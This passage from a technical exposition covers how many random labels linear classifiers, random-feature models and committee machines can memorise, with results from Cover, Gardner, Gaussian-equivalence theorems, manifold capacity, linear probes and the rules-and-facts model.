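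Storing labels is also much easier than storing inputs. *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)* (2025) examines random-feature models trained by least squares. These models memorise the labels once N reaches P, but the training inputs can feasibly be recovered from the trained model only when N is well above D × P. By that rule, the classifier with 100 raw inputs and 1,000 features could memorise 1,000 labels by least squares, but fewer than ten of its training inputs could be recovered. This is plausible because each input consists of 100 numbers and each label of only one.

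### A linear part and an effective noise

General position is enough to determine the capacity at zero margin, but anything beyond that also depends on the distribution of the features. Random features are hard to analyse directly because all N of them depend on only D inputs. In a large system, a much simpler Gaussian model often gives the same results.

The first step is to split the activation into three parts. Let u be a standard Gaussian variable, which is what fⱼ·x looks like for a typical input:

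σ(u) = μ_0 + μ_1 u + μ_* s(u)

Here μ_0 is the mean of σ(u), μ_1 is the mean of uσ(u), and μ_*² is the remaining variance, which equals the mean of σ(u)² minus μ_0² minus μ_1². The remainder s(u) has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with u.

The second step is to replace s(fⱼ·x) with an independent Gaussian number ξⱼ for every feature and every pattern. The result is the Gaussian equivalent of the feature map:

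hⱼ ≈ μ_0 + μ_1 (fⱼ·x) + μ_* ξⱼ

This works because random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. With D = 100, the inner product of two of the fⱼ typically has a magnitude of about 0.1, and so does the correlation between the linear parts of the two features. The remainders have a correlation of at most 0.01, or at most 0.001 for odd activations such as sign and erf.

| Activation | μ_0 | μ_1 | μ_* | Noise share of the variance |
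|---|---|---|---|---|
| u (linear) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| erf(u) | 0 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 9% |
| ReLU | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 27% |
| sign(u) | 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 36% |
| u² | 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 100% |

The name "noise" is slightly misleading because the remainder is a fixed function of the input. A pattern gets the same values each time it appears, so the readout can use them to store the pattern's label. The linear part spans only D dimensions, so any capacity beyond 2D comes from the remainder.

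The replacement assumes that N and P grow in proportion to D, and it can fail otherwise. For example, the 1,000 squared features of ten inputs are pure noise according to the table, but they span only 55 dimensions. Correlations of order 1/D between the remainders can be ignored when N is of order D, but they add up when N is of order D². *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (2025) finds that random features in this quadratic regime do not always behave like their Gaussian equivalent. For random labels at zero margin, the capacity is still twice the number of dimensions spanned, provided the features are in general position within that space, because Cover's theorem does not use the Gaussian model.

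### Stretching the features

The Gaussian equivalent has a very uneven covariance. With 1,000 sign features of 100 raw inputs, its variance averages about 6.7 in the 100 directions that carry the linear part and is about 0.36 in each of the other 900.

Changing the features from h to Ah, where A is an invertible matrix, does not affect the capacity at zero margin. The weights (Aᵀ)⁻¹w give the same outputs on Ah as w gives on h, so the same labellings are separable. The margin generally does change, because it is measured with weights of a fixed length and these two weight vectors generally differ in length.

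*The generalization error of max-margin linear classifiers* (Montanari, Ruan and colleagues, 2020) proves a formula for the largest margin when the inputs are Gaussian with variance bounded above and below in every direction. The formula gives a margin of about 0.7 for 500 random patterns when applied to the Gaussian equivalent of those 1,000 sign features. For 1,000 uncorrelated features with the same total variance, the margin is 1.03.

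They conjectured that real random features have the same margin and the same error on new data as their Gaussian equivalent. They tested this on ReLU features with 200 and 400 raw inputs and twice as many patterns, and the simulations agreed closely with the formula. If the conjecture holds, the activation, once its mean is removed, affects the margin and error only through μ_1 and μ_*. To test this, they built a quite different activation with the same two values as ReLU, and its results were almost indistinguishable from ReLU's.

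### Proving universality for the margin

A universality theorem shows that a result calculated for Gaussian data also holds for a wider class of data. Earlier theorems for random features covered training losses that average over the patterns. Universality is harder to prove for the margin because it is a minimum over all patterns, so a single unusual pattern could change it.

Montanari, Ruan and colleagues (2023) overcame this difficulty in *Universality of max-margin classifiers*. For a given κ, they consider the smallest achievable average squared shortfall from κ. Earlier work could be extended to show that this average is nearly the same for random features and for their Gaussian equivalent. But a margin of κ is possible exactly when the average is zero, so nearly equal averages do not guarantee similar margins. The average could be zero in one model and 0.0001 in the other because one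 pattern in a million misses κ by a lot, and the margins could then in principle be far apart.

The proof rules this out using the support vectors, the patterns exactly at the margin. The best weight vector is a weighted sum of them, and the largest margin equals the length of the shortest vector Σ uᵢyᵢhᵢ with non-negative coefficients uᵢ that add up to 1. If only a few patterns had nonzero coefficients, this vector's length would be of order √N, whereas giving all P patterns the same coefficient keeps the length bounded. The best coefficients must therefore be spread over a number of patterns proportional to P, with none larger than a constant divided by P.

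The largest margin is then at most a constant times the *average* shortfall below κ, so it is close to κ when the average shortfall is tiny. Gardner's calculation for Gaussian inputs predicts Φ(κ)P support vectors at capacity, which is also proportional to P.

The theorem requires Gaussian raw inputs, random unit vectors fⱼ, and N, P and D that grow in proportion. The labels may be coin flips or depend on one direction in the raw inputs. The activation must be nonlinear and twice differentiable with bounded derivatives, and both σ(u) and its second derivative must average to zero, as they do for tanh and erf. The theorem does not cover ReLU or sign, although the same behaviour is expected for them and simulations support this. A second version of the theorem replaces random features with independent, non-Gaussian inputs.

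### Random labels on real images

Photographs are not Gaussian vectors, so none of these theorems applies to them directly. The evidence for images comes from the 2023 random-label experiments by Gerace and colleagues, in which the squared loss began to rise at load 1 and the hinge loss at load 2.

Each of the three image datasets had a different feature map. MNIST (handwritten digits) was passed through random projections followed by erf. CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object) was converted to greyscale, then passed through random projections followed by ReLU. Fashion-MNIST (images of clothing) was passed through a scattering transform, a designed set of features with no randomness. Two synthetic datasets served for comparison, one with independent Gaussian inputs and one drawn from two Gaussian clouds.

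They trained a readout at a range of loads to minimise a loss plus a penalty proportional to |w|². The squared loss has an explicit solution. For the hinge loss they used a standard support vector machine program, but it converged poorly when the penalty was almost zero, so they switched to a slower general-purpose solver.

With a penalty of 10⁻¹⁵, the losses for all five datasets fell on the curve predicted for independent Gaussian inputs, with one curve for each loss function. For features in general position, Cover's theorem already determines the loads at which these curves rise above zero but not their heights beyond those loads, so the agreement in height is the informative result.

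With a larger penalty, the curves for different datasets separated, because penalising |w|² makes the loss depend on the covariance of the features, just as fixing the length of w makes the margin depend on it. Gerace and colleagues therefore measured the covariance of each dataset's features and calculated the loss for a single Gaussian cloud with that covariance. The predicted loss again matched simulations averaged over ten runs. It also matched for a greyscale version of Tiny ImageNet, with 100,000 images in 200 classes, passed through tanh features.

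Their proof is for mixtures of Gaussian clouds, not images. With random labels and the usual convex losses, the centres of the clouds have no effect on the loss in a large system, because roughly half the patterns in each cloud have each label, so shifting the outputs of a whole cloud helps one half and hurts the other. If all the clouds also have the same covariance, the mixture has the same loss as a single cloud. If, in addition, the penalty goes to zero, the loss doesn't depend on the covariance either, by the same change of variables that leaves the zero-margin capacity unchanged. For the squared loss without a penalty, this remains true even if the clouds have different covariances.

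For other losses, the shared covariance is a restriction. Gerace and colleagues built a counterexample with two clouds in 900 dimensions, each varying mostly in directions where the other hardly varied. The loss on these two clouds differed slightly from the loss on a single cloud with the same overall covariance.

Real image classes do not share a covariance either. In raw CIFAR-10, airplane images have a visibly different correlation pattern from automobile and truck images. The patterns look much more alike after random or scattering features are applied, which may explain why the fit is so good. Very small deviations appeared on raw images from all four collections.

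So the agreement for images has been observed and has a plausible explanation, but it has not been proved. Universality is also unproved for the number of misclassified patterns, which is not a convex loss. Gerace and colleagues conjecture that it holds there too, but their proof relies on replica formulas that have been established only for convex losses.

### The peak in test error

The interpolation threshold is the largest number of patterns that a training method can fit with zero training error. For random labels, it is N for least squares and 2N for methods that only have to match each label's sign. The error on new data often peaks sharply near this threshold.

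Least squares with N = 1,000 uncorrelated Gaussian features and random labels shows why. When the number of patterns P is below N, many weight vectors fit the labels exactly, and the shortest has an average squared length of P/(N − P − 1). This is about 1 at 500 patterns, 9 at 900 and 110 at 990. When P exceeds N, no exact fit exists, and the average squared length of the least-squares solution is N/(P − N − 1), which falls to about 10 at 1,100 patterns and 2 at 1,500.

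When P is close to N, the equations nearly determine the weights, and some combinations of features hardly vary across the training patterns. Fitting the labels along those combinations requires very large weights. The variance of the output on a new input equals the squared length of the weight vector w, so at 990 patterns the output's magnitude is typically around 10, although the labels are ±1.

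With coin-flip labels, this doesn't increase the error on new data, which is 50 per cent anyway. If the labels are partly predictable, the unpredictable part still has this effect, and it outweighs what the classifier has learned about the predictable part.

Gerace, Loureiro and colleagues (2020), in *Generalisation error in learning with random features and the hidden manifold model*, used the replica method to calculate the error for a general choice of frozen vectors and loss functions. In their main example, the features are signs, there are three patterns per raw input, and the labels follow a linear rule in the raw inputs. As N increases, the test error for the squared loss peaks at N = P. For the logistic loss, which resembles a smoothed hinge loss, the peak comes at a smaller N, where the patterns first become linearly separable. This N is P/2 for effectively random labels and smaller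 for labels that follow a rule.

The peak depends on the training method as much as on the model. A stronger penalty on large weights lowers it. With the best penalty at each N, the error in this example approaches 17 per cent for the squared loss and 16 per cent for the logistic loss as N grows.

Error often, but not always, falls a second time beyond the peak, a pattern known as double descent. In one example from the 2020 paper by Montanari and colleagues, which uses uncorrelated Gaussian inputs, the error of the maximum-margin classifier only increases as N/P rises above the threshold. Each extra input in that example also makes the rule to be learned more complicated. With random features, the rule stays the same as N grows, and the error in the paper's calculations falls steadily.

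Their comparison also casts doubt on the margin as a guide to test error. The margin improves in the example where the error gets worse. A standard margin-based bound on the error was above 100 per cent in all their examples, even after they dropped a factor of 4 from it.

The choice of frozen vectors also has some effect. In the 2020 calculations by Gerace and colleagues, mutually orthogonal vectors gave a lower error than independent Gaussian ones and needed fewer features to separate labels that follow a rule. Orthogonal vectors have no such advantage for coin-flip labels, because the capacity is 2N in both cases.

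### Infinitely many features

If N grows while P and D stay fixed, the capacity of 2N grows without limit. The inner product of two feature vectors, divided by N, then settles down to a fixed function of the two inputs, called a kernel:

K(x, x′) = average over random f of σ(f·x)σ(f·x′)

For sign features, a fraction θ/π of the random planes separate two inputs at an angle θ, so the kernel is 1 − 2θ/π. A kernel method works with the P × P table of these values without computing any features. This takes time of order P² or more, and random features became popular in machine learning as a faster approximation.

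With the usual non-polynomial kernels, every labelling of distinct inputs is separable (for sign and ReLU, no two inputs may point in the same or opposite directions). The number of separable patterns is therefore no longer a useful measure, but the length of the weight vector still is. For inputs with pairwise angles of at least θ, Becchetti and colleagues prove that enough sign features can separate every labelling with a margin of at least a constant times √(θN/P), apart from a factor that changes very slowly with P.

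The Gaussian equivalent shows where the labels go. Montanari and colleagues took the limit of many features per raw input, with the number of patterns per raw input fixed. The maximum-margin classifier on the features then behaves like a linear classifier on the D raw inputs that maximises the smallest value of

μ_1 yᵢ(v·xᵢ) + μ_* uᵢ

over all patterns. Here v holds D weights, and uᵢ is a separate allowance for each pattern. The allowances draw on the same budget as the weights, since |v|² + |u|²/D must equal 1. So the linear part looks for a rule that holds across patterns, and the effective noise gives each pattern a private store for whatever the rule gets wrong. All the training labels come out right, but on new inputs only the linear rule is of any use.

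In *Exact Gap between Generalization Error and Uniform Convergence in Random Feature Models*, Yang, Bai and Mei (2021) calculated the squared length of the shortest weight vector that fits the training data exactly, in the kernel limit. If the targets follow a linear function exactly, this squared length levels off as the number of patterns P grows. If the targets contain noise, it grows in proportion to P.

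When the labels are random, the features are scaled to variance 1 and there are many more patterns than raw inputs, each label adds to N|w|² roughly one divided by the noise share of the feature variance. That is about 2.8 for sign features, 3.8 for ReLU with its mean removed and 12 for erf. Erf is so close to linear over the usual range of inputs that its features can fit little beyond a linear rule.

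## Correlated inputs and partly predictable labels

In real data, similar inputs usually have the same label, and a rule often predicts most of the labels but not all. Cover's count cannot describe such labels because it gives every labelling equal weight. The limit from the cavity method still applies to them. The patterns' squared shortfalls can sum to at most N, and a pattern with a coin-flip label adds ½ to that sum on average.

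When the labels are coin flips, correlation among the inputs lowers the zero-margin capacity only if it reduces the number of dimensions they span. In *Storage capacity of a two-layer perceptron with fixed preprocessing*, Bethge, Kühn and Horner (1994) analyzed a code that splits the input bits into blocks of n and replaces each block with 2ⁿ features, exactly one of which is 1. Splitting 100 bits into blocks of five gives 640 features, but they span only 621 dimensions because the features in each block add up to 1. The capacity is about 1,240 patterns, compared with 200 for the raw bits.

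Requiring a positive margin lowers the capacity of this code. Each feature is 1 for only one input in 32 and so varies little, and weights of the usual length therefore produce small outputs. At κ = 0.2 the classifier stores about 280 patterns, while one with 640 uncorrelated features of variance 1 would store about 940.

### Similar inputs with different labels

Capacity can fall below 2 when the labels depend on the inputs in an awkward way. López, Schröder and Opper, in *Storage of correlated patterns in a perceptron*, considered patterns that come in pairs. Multiply each input by its label, and let θ be the angle between the two resulting vectors of a pair. Similar inputs with the same label have a small θ, and similar inputs with different labels have a θ close to 180 degrees. Different pairs are uncorrelated. At zero margin, the replica method gives

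1/α_c = 1/4 + θ/360°.

The budget gives the same formula. The weights affect a pair only through their projection onto the plane spanned by its two vectors, and both labels are right when this projected point lies in a wedge with an opening angle of 180° − θ. Before any correction, the point has a Gaussian distribution. With probability (180° − θ)/360° it is already in the wedge and needs no correction. With probability ½ it is nearest to an edge, and its mean squared distance from the wedge is 1. With the remaining probability, θ/360°, it is nearest to the corner, and the mean squared distance is 2. The mean squared correction is therefore ½ + θ/180° per pair, or half that per pattern.

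If the two inputs in a pair are identical and share a label, the second adds no constraint and the capacity is 4. The capacity falls to 2.4 at 60 degrees, 2 at 90 degrees and 1.71 at 120 degrees, and approaches 4/3 as θ approaches 180 degrees. Near 180 degrees, giving the two inputs the same label is equivalent to giving opposite labels to two almost identical inputs. The hyperplane has to pass between them, which removes one dimension of the weights per pair. The P/2 pairs leave N − P/2 dimensions, in which each pair still acts as one ordinary pattern. Setting P/2 equal to 2(N − P/2) gives P = 4N/3. At exactly 180 degrees the capacity drops to zero, because the equivalent problem assigns two labels to the same input.

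Simulations with 100 weights agreed with the formula. For larger groups of m patterns, López and colleagues found that the lowest possible capacity is 2m/(2m − 1). This approaches 1 as m grows but never goes below it, as Cover's theorem requires for inputs in general position. Fontanari and Meir had earlier calculated that the capacity falls to zero, a result López and colleagues traced to an error in one of the equations.

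A capacity of 4/3 is consistent with Cover's result that nearly all labellings are separable below load 2. Only one labelling in 2^(P/2) gives the two members of every pair different labels, so nearly all labellings can be separable even if none of these are. With coin-flip labels, half the pairs have an angle θ and the other half 180° − θ. Each pattern then takes up half a dimension on average, so the capacity is 2 again.

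Predicting a random sequence causes a similar problem. Suppose each input consists of N successive values of the sequence, the label is the sign of the next value, and the window moves forward one step at a time. The labels are random, but each one reappears in the inputs of the next N patterns, so inputs and labels are not independent. Earlier work that López and colleagues cite found a capacity of about 1.82 for sequences of ±1 and 1.88 for Gaussian sequences. A classifier with 1,000 weights can thus reproduce about 1,820 successive steps of a random ±1 sequence, 9 per cent fewer than with unrelated inputs. The formula for pairs shows how such dependence can lower capacity, but it does not predict these numbers.

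In *Generalization from correlated sets of patterns in the perceptron*, Borra, Cosentino Lagomarsino and colleagues (2019) defined a kind of generalisation in which a perceptron must give the right label to each stored pattern and to a partner at a fixed distance from it. They found that this is possible at any distance, but the capacity falls as the distance grows. By the formula above, partners that differ in 10 per cent of their bits reduce the capacity from 2 patterns per weight to 1.42, not counting the partners.

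### Groups that share a label

Photographs of a dog can vary in angle, lighting and distance, but a classifier should give them all the same label. *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds* (Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky, 2017) extends Gardner's calculation from single inputs to groups of such variants, called manifolds. A manifold may contain infinitely many points, and all of them share one label, chosen by coin flip. The manifold capacity is the largest number of manifolds per weight that a linear classifier can separate.

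Suppose each group varies in d directions. If the groups are tiny, they act as single points and the capacity is 2 groups per weight. If they are enormous, the weight vector must be perpendicular to all d directions of every group, since otherwise some point would be on the wrong side. With N weights and G groups, this leaves N − Gd dimensions in which to classify G points, so at capacity G = 2(N − Gd), which gives G = 2N/(1 + 2d). The capacity for groups of any size lies between these two values. For d = 25 and 1,000 weights, it is between 39 and 2,000 groups.

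Between these extremes, size matters through an effective margin. Take a ball of radius r, measured relative to the distance of its centre from the origin. A weight vector of length √N has a component of about 1 along each of the ball's d directions, so the worst point in the ball has a stability about r√d below that of the centre. The centre therefore needs a margin of r√d. For d of about 5 or more, Chung and colleagues find

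capacity in groups ≈ α_c((κ + r√d)/√(1 + r²)),

where α_c is Gardner's function for single points. The denominator corrects for points at the edge of the ball being longer vectors than its centre. For balls with d = 25 and κ = 0, the formula gives:

| Radius r | Groups per weight | Groups for 1,000 weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 960 |
| 0.2 | 0.53 | 530 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 170 |
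| 1 | 0.07 | 70 |

While r is small, doubling the radius costs as much as quadrupling the number of dimensions.

The formula for balls also gives a good approximation for real groups, which are not balls, if we use an effective radius and an effective dimension. The maximum-margin weight vector is a weighted sum of one point from each group's convex hull, which Chung and colleagues call the group's anchor point. This point moves as the other groups change. Its typical distance from the group's centre gives the effective radius, and the spread of its directions gives the effective dimension.

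The effective dimension can be much smaller than the actual one. In one example, an ellipsoid has 10 long axes and 190 axes a tenth as long. When the long axes are shorter than about 0.3, the effective dimension is only about 14. When the ellipsoid is much larger, the short axes also matter, and the effective dimension approaches 200. The theory also matched simulations of ellipsoids whose proportions came from one class of photographs, as represented in the last layer of the image classifier GoogLeNet. But it assumes that different groups point in unrelated directions, which may not be true of real classes.

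Unbalanced labels raise the capacity less for groups than for points. If a fraction f of the groups has the rarer label, the capacity rises substantially only when fr² is far below 1. For larger groups, it stays close to 1/d, however rare the label is.

Clark and Sompolinsky rederived the manifold capacity with the cavity method and found that their shortcut of ignoring correlations again gives the right answer. *Linear Readout of Neural Manifolds with Continuous Variables* (2026) replaces the two labels with a number, such as an angle, that the readout must match to within a tolerance ε. For large sets of points with correlated target values, the capacity depends on the tolerance only through ε/(σ√(1−ρ)), where σ is the scale of the targets and ρ their correlation. Correlated targets are therefore as easy to fit as uncorrelated ones with the smaller scale σ√(1−ρ).

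### Comparing the layers of a network

Manifold capacity can show whether a network has made classes easier to separate. It is measured by projecting a layer's activations onto random directions and finding the smallest number of directions at which the classes usually remain separable. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) defines the capacity as the number of classes divided by this critical dimension, and uses it with related measures to diagnose failures on new data. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) uses the critical dimension to measure how far a network has learned features suited to its task. A lower critical dimension means the classes are less tangled.

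Chun, Polo and Chung (2026), in *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tracked the capacity while a language model reasoned step by step. Their main model, Ministral 3 8B Reasoning, evaluated nested Boolean expressions with 31 operations each. Its final answer was right for 99 per cent of 256 expressions when it wrote out its steps, and for 59 per cent when it had to answer immediately. For each operation, they divided the expressions by whether that operation's result was true or false, and measured how separable the two classes were in the model's activations.

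The capacity for an operation rose sharply just before the model wrote down the result, then fell back to baseline. It rose again, less strongly, when a later step used the result. A linear classifier trained on the same activations could still recover the result long after the capacity had fallen. Chun and colleagues conclude that the model makes a result easily separable only while the result is needed, which leaves room for other results. The same pattern appeared in two other models and in a task where the model checked applicants against eligibility rules.

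Cover's theorem provides a baseline for such measurements. With coin-flip labels on 256 items, the critical dimension would be about 128, so the capacity for two classes would be 2/128, or about 0.016. The critical dimension for coin-flip labels grows in proportion to the number of items, so capacities from samples of different sizes are not directly comparable.

### What a linear probe's accuracy means

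The classifier that Chun and colleagues trained for comparison is a linear probe. Researchers train probes on a network's activations to test whether the activations contain some information, such as whether a sentence is true. A probe on N features can fit almost any labelling of fewer than 2N examples in general position, so perfect training accuracy on such a set is no evidence that the activations contain the information. With 4,096 features, a probe can fit labels assigned by coin flips to 8,000 examples more often than not.

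Training accuracy is still inflated when the number of examples is well above that limit. At four examples per feature, the best possible weights classify close to 94 per cent of coin-flip labels correctly, by Gardner and Derrida's estimate, and least squares on Gaussian features classifies about 72 per cent correctly. Perfect accuracy, however, becomes strong evidence against coin-flip labels as the number of examples per feature rises. If 3,000 examples had coin-flip labels, the probability that a probe with 1,000 features could separate them would be below 10⁻⁷⁰.

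Accuracy on unseen examples is a better test, but it can also mislead. Chun and colleagues cite several studies in which probes did well on control tasks with random labels by exploiting the high dimension of the activations or regularities in the network's architecture. They also note that a probe's accuracy depends on choices such as the optimiser and the penalty on large weights. The critical dimension involves no training, so it avoids these choices.

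### Labels that follow a noisy rule

Separability also matters to statisticians who use logistic regression. This method assumes that an input x has the label +1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β·x)), and estimates β by maximising the likelihood of the observed labels. If some weight vector separates the data, making it longer always increases the likelihood, so no finite β maximises it and the estimate does not exist.

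Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, proved where this happens for Gaussian inputs when the labels really do follow such a rule. Let X be the component of an input along the rule's direction, scaled to variance 1, and let γ be the standard deviation of β·x. In the notation of the Gardner calculation, where B(κ) = 1/α_c(κ) is the average cost of a pattern at margin κ, their result is

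1/α_c = min over s of E B(−s yX).

The weights can have a component s along the rule's direction without using any of the budget, because this is only one of N directions. The component adds s yX to each pattern's margin, which is positive if the label agrees with the rule and negative if it doesn't. The general formula also includes a bias. When the labels are unrelated to the inputs and 90 per cent of them are alike, it gives the capacity of 3.9 patterns per weight found earlier.

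With no signal, the best s is zero and the capacity is 2. At γ = 2, the rule's more likely label is right 78 per cent of the time and the capacity is about 2.9. The capacity grows without limit as γ increases. For a fixed γ, it does not depend on the covariance of the inputs. Candès and Sur checked the formula on simulated datasets of 4,000 patterns. In the unbalanced case, all the datasets were separable below 3.6 patterns per weight, and none were above 4.2.

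*The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) extends the result to many other models of binary labels and to elliptical input distributions. Deng, Kammoun and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *A model of Double Descent for High-dimensional Binary Linear Classification*, extended it to labels that depend partly on inputs the classifier does not receive, and to two Gaussian clouds with one label each. If the centres of the clouds are two standard deviations apart, their formula gives a capacity of about 3.7. They also showed that gradient descent on the logistic loss converges to the maximum-likelihood weights when the data are not separable, and converges in direction to the maximum-margin weights when they are.

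### Rules and facts

Some labels that contradict a rule are worth remembering, such as the past tense of an irregular verb, though in logistic regression they are usually regarded as noise. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) studies a model in which a share ε of the labels, called facts, are coin flips and the rest follow a linear rule exactly. The learner doesn't know which labels are facts, and must both recall them and apply the rule to new inputs.

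For a linear classifier trained with the hinge loss and almost no penalty on large weights, the load α up to which it fits every label satisfies

1 = α [½ − ((1−ε)/π) arctan(α(1−ε)/π)].

Candès and Sur's minimization gives the same equation when the labels follow this model instead of the logistic one. The minimum is at s = α(1−ε)/π.

When all the labels are random, ε = 1 and the arctangent term vanishes, so the threshold is α = 2. At ε = 0.1, solving numerically gives a threshold of about 3.8. As ε goes to zero, the threshold grows like (2π²/(3ε))^(1/3). The least-squares threshold is 1 for every positive ε.

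| Share of random labels ε | Patterns per weight | Random labels fitted by 1,000 weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2,000 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 1,120 |
| 0.1 | 3.81 | 381 |
| 0.01 | 8.5 | 85 |
| 0.001 | 18.6 | 19 |

Because of the cube root, the rule helps surprisingly little. Reducing the share of random labels from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent raises the threshold only fivefold, so the classifier fits far fewer random labels in total. To fit thousands of patterns that follow the rule, the weights have to stay close to it, which makes exceptions far from the rule's hyperplane very hard to fit. In the logistic model, most exceptions lie near the hyperplane, where they are easy to fit. When 22 per cent of labels contradict the rule, the classifier can therefore fit 2.9 patterns per weight in the logistic model but only 2.3 in the rules-and-facts model.

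A linear classifier cannot both learn the rule and memorize the random labels well, because if it learned the rule perfectly, it would get half the random labels wrong. Farné and colleagues found no penalty on large weights that makes both kinds of error reasonably small.

### Recalling the exceptions with fixed features

A random-feature classifier can do better because the effective noise in its features lets it store the exceptions. With infinitely many nonlinear features and a small enough penalty, it recalls every training label. The remaining question is how this affects its predictions on new inputs.

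For least squares, the answer follows from the kernel, because a new input resembles the training inputs only through the kernel's linear part. The term μ_*² therefore appears in the equations for the weights only as an addition to the penalty λ. The error on new inputs depends only on (λ + μ_*²)/μ_1², and Farné and colleagues show that the best value of this ratio is π/(2(1−ε)²) − 1. The penalty and the effective noise work equally well for learning the rule, but only the penalty damages recall, so the ideal activation reaches this ratio with λ = 0.

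Noise makes up a share 1 − 2(1−ε)²/π of such an activation's variance. This share is 36 per cent when facts are very rare, the same as for the sign function, and 48 per cent at ε = 0.1. ReLU, at 27 per cent, and erf, at 9 per cent, are too close to linear. With either of them, least squares learns the rule best with a positive penalty, but it then forgets some facts. With an activation above the ideal share, it recalls every fact but learns the rule less well.

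The hinge loss behaves similarly, except that no kernel achieves both its lowest error on new inputs and perfect recall. The differences in error are small. With ε = 0.1 and 2.2 patterns per raw input, the lowest possible error on new inputs is 20.1 per cent. Least squares reaches 20.8 per cent, and the hinge loss with ReLU features reaches 20.3 per cent.

As the amount of data grows, the lowest possible error falls in proportion to D/P, but the error of least squares falls only as √(D/P), whatever the kernel and penalty. Numerical results for the hinge loss suggest the same slower rate. Farné and colleagues leave open whether any neural network can achieve the D/P rate and still remember the facts.

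### Exceptions in trained networks

Farné and colleagues built a version of the task from CIFAR-10 photographs. Cats are labeled +1 and dogs −1, and images of automobiles with random labels serve as the facts. Kernel methods again showed a trade-off between recall and accuracy on new cats and dogs. But two kernels with the same μ_1 and μ_* no longer gave the same results, so these two numbers do not fully determine a kernel's performance on real images.

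They then compared networks with trained and untrained features, using 6,144 training images, of which 1,228 were automobiles. They trained each network without a penalty, froze its features, and fitted a new linear readout by least squares with a range of penalties. With the untrained features of a two-layer convolutional network, a readout could recall all the random labels, but the readout that did best on new images failed to recall a substantial share of them. Training the two layers improved both recall and accuracy on new images but did not completely remove the trade-off. With the trained features of a four-layer network, the readout that did best on new images also recalled every random label.

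The comparison used five training runs on a single set of images and labels, and Farné and colleagues caution that it does not show that depth alone is the cause. Training whole networks with different penalties gave similar results, although some of those runs stopped before converging.

The two-layer network has 14,204 features, more than the number of training images, so its readout can fit any labels even if the features are untrained. The four-layer network has only 432 features, yet its readout fitted 6,144 labels, about 14 per weight. The random labels alone amount to 2.8 per weight. A readout on fixed features could not have fitted so many labels, and the untrained version of the same network did fail to fit the random ones. Training must therefore have built the random labels into the features, using the network's 2.7 million adjustable weights.

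## Networks with trained hidden layers

To judge whether training a network's hidden layers is a real gain, we have to divide the number of patterns by the number of trained weights in the hidden layers and the readout combined. By this measure, Farné and colleagues' four-layer network fitted only about 0.002 labels per weight, although their experiment did not try to find the most it could fit.

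The limit can be calculated for committee machines, which have one layer of K hidden units and a fixed output layer:

output = sign(c₁g(h₁) + c₂g(h₂) + … + c_K g(h_K))

Here h_k is the weighted sum of the inputs to unit k, g is the activation function, and each c_k is fixed at +1 or −1. Training changes only the weights inside the sums h_k. If g is the sign function and every c_k is +1, the output is a majority vote, which explains the name.

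In a tree committee machine, each of the K hidden units has its own D/K inputs, so the number of trained weights N is D. In a fully connected committee machine, every unit receives all D inputs, so N is KD. With a linear activation, both machines are linear classifiers on D inputs and store 2D patterns, which is 2 per weight for the tree machine and 2/K per weight for the fully connected one. Any capacity above 2 patterns per weight must therefore come from the nonlinearity.

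### How the activation enters

Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2020), in *Activation function dependence of the storage capacity of treelike neural networks*, calculated the capacity of the tree machine for a general activation, in the limit of many hidden units with many inputs each. As in Gardner's calculation, they compare copies of the network that fit the same patterns. If the hidden weights of two copies have overlap q, the sums h_k in the two copies are Gaussian with correlation q. The total that reaches the output adds up many independent units, so it is Gaussian too. Its covariance between the copies is

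q̃ = covariance of g(u) and g(v),

where u and v are standard Gaussian variables with correlation q. In the part of Gardner's formula that describes the patterns, q̃ replaces q and the variance of g(u) replaces 1. The part that measures the space of weights stays the same.

At capacity q approaches 1, so the result depends only on how far the outputs of two almost identical copies differ. A small change in h_k changes g(h_k) by the slope of g times that change. This gives

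capacity at margin κ = gain × α_c(κ/s), with gain = (mean of g′(u)²)/s²,

where s is the standard deviation of g(u) and α_c is Gardner's function. The gain measures how strongly a small change in the weights moves the output, relative to the output's usual size. For ReLU the slope is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, so the mean squared slope is 0.5. The variance is 0.34, the gain is 1.47, and the zero-margin capacity comes out at 2.93.

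The gain is also the average degree of the activation. Any activation can be written as a sum of uncorrelated polynomials of degree 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the average weights each degree by its share of the variance. The average degree is 1 for a linear activation, 1.23 for erf, which is nearly linear, and 2 for u². Any nonlinearity raises the average above 1 and this estimate above 2.

### Correcting the replica answer

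The formula assumes replica symmetry, which is safe for a linear classifier because its solutions form a convex region. With a trained hidden layer, the region is no longer convex. For example, one solution may classify a pattern correctly with the first hidden unit responding strongly and the second off, and another may do so with the roles reversed. If the two solutions are averaged, both units may be off and the pattern may get the wrong label. With the activation u², reversing the signs of all of a hidden unit's input weights leaves its output unchanged, but the average of the original and reversed weights is zero.

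At low loads, the assumption still holds in the tree machine, but it fails above about 1.72 patterns per weight for ReLU and erf, and 1.75 for tanh. Above these loads, solutions fall into nested groups and the simple formula overestimates the capacity. The one-step calculation, which allows one level of groups, gives a lower estimate.

Annesi, Malatesta and Zamponi (2025), in *Exact full-RSB SAT/UNSAT transition in infinitely wide two-layer neural networks*, solved the equations with the full hierarchy approximated by 100 levels. They followed the rate at which the logarithm of the solution volume falls as the margin increases, because the equations are awkward at the capacity itself. Near capacity, the inverse of this rate falls linearly to zero, so they extrapolated to the load where it vanishes. This linear decrease is expected from the physics of packed spheres, but nobody has yet proved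 it.

| Activation | Simple estimate | One-step estimate | Full hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| tanh | 2.356 | 2.306 | 2.305 |
| erf | 2.451 | 2.375 | 2.373 |
| Swish (a smooth relative of ReLU) | 2.424 | 2.386 | 2.384 |
| ReLU | 2.934 | 2.664 | 2.650 |
| u² | 4 | 3.375 | not calculated |

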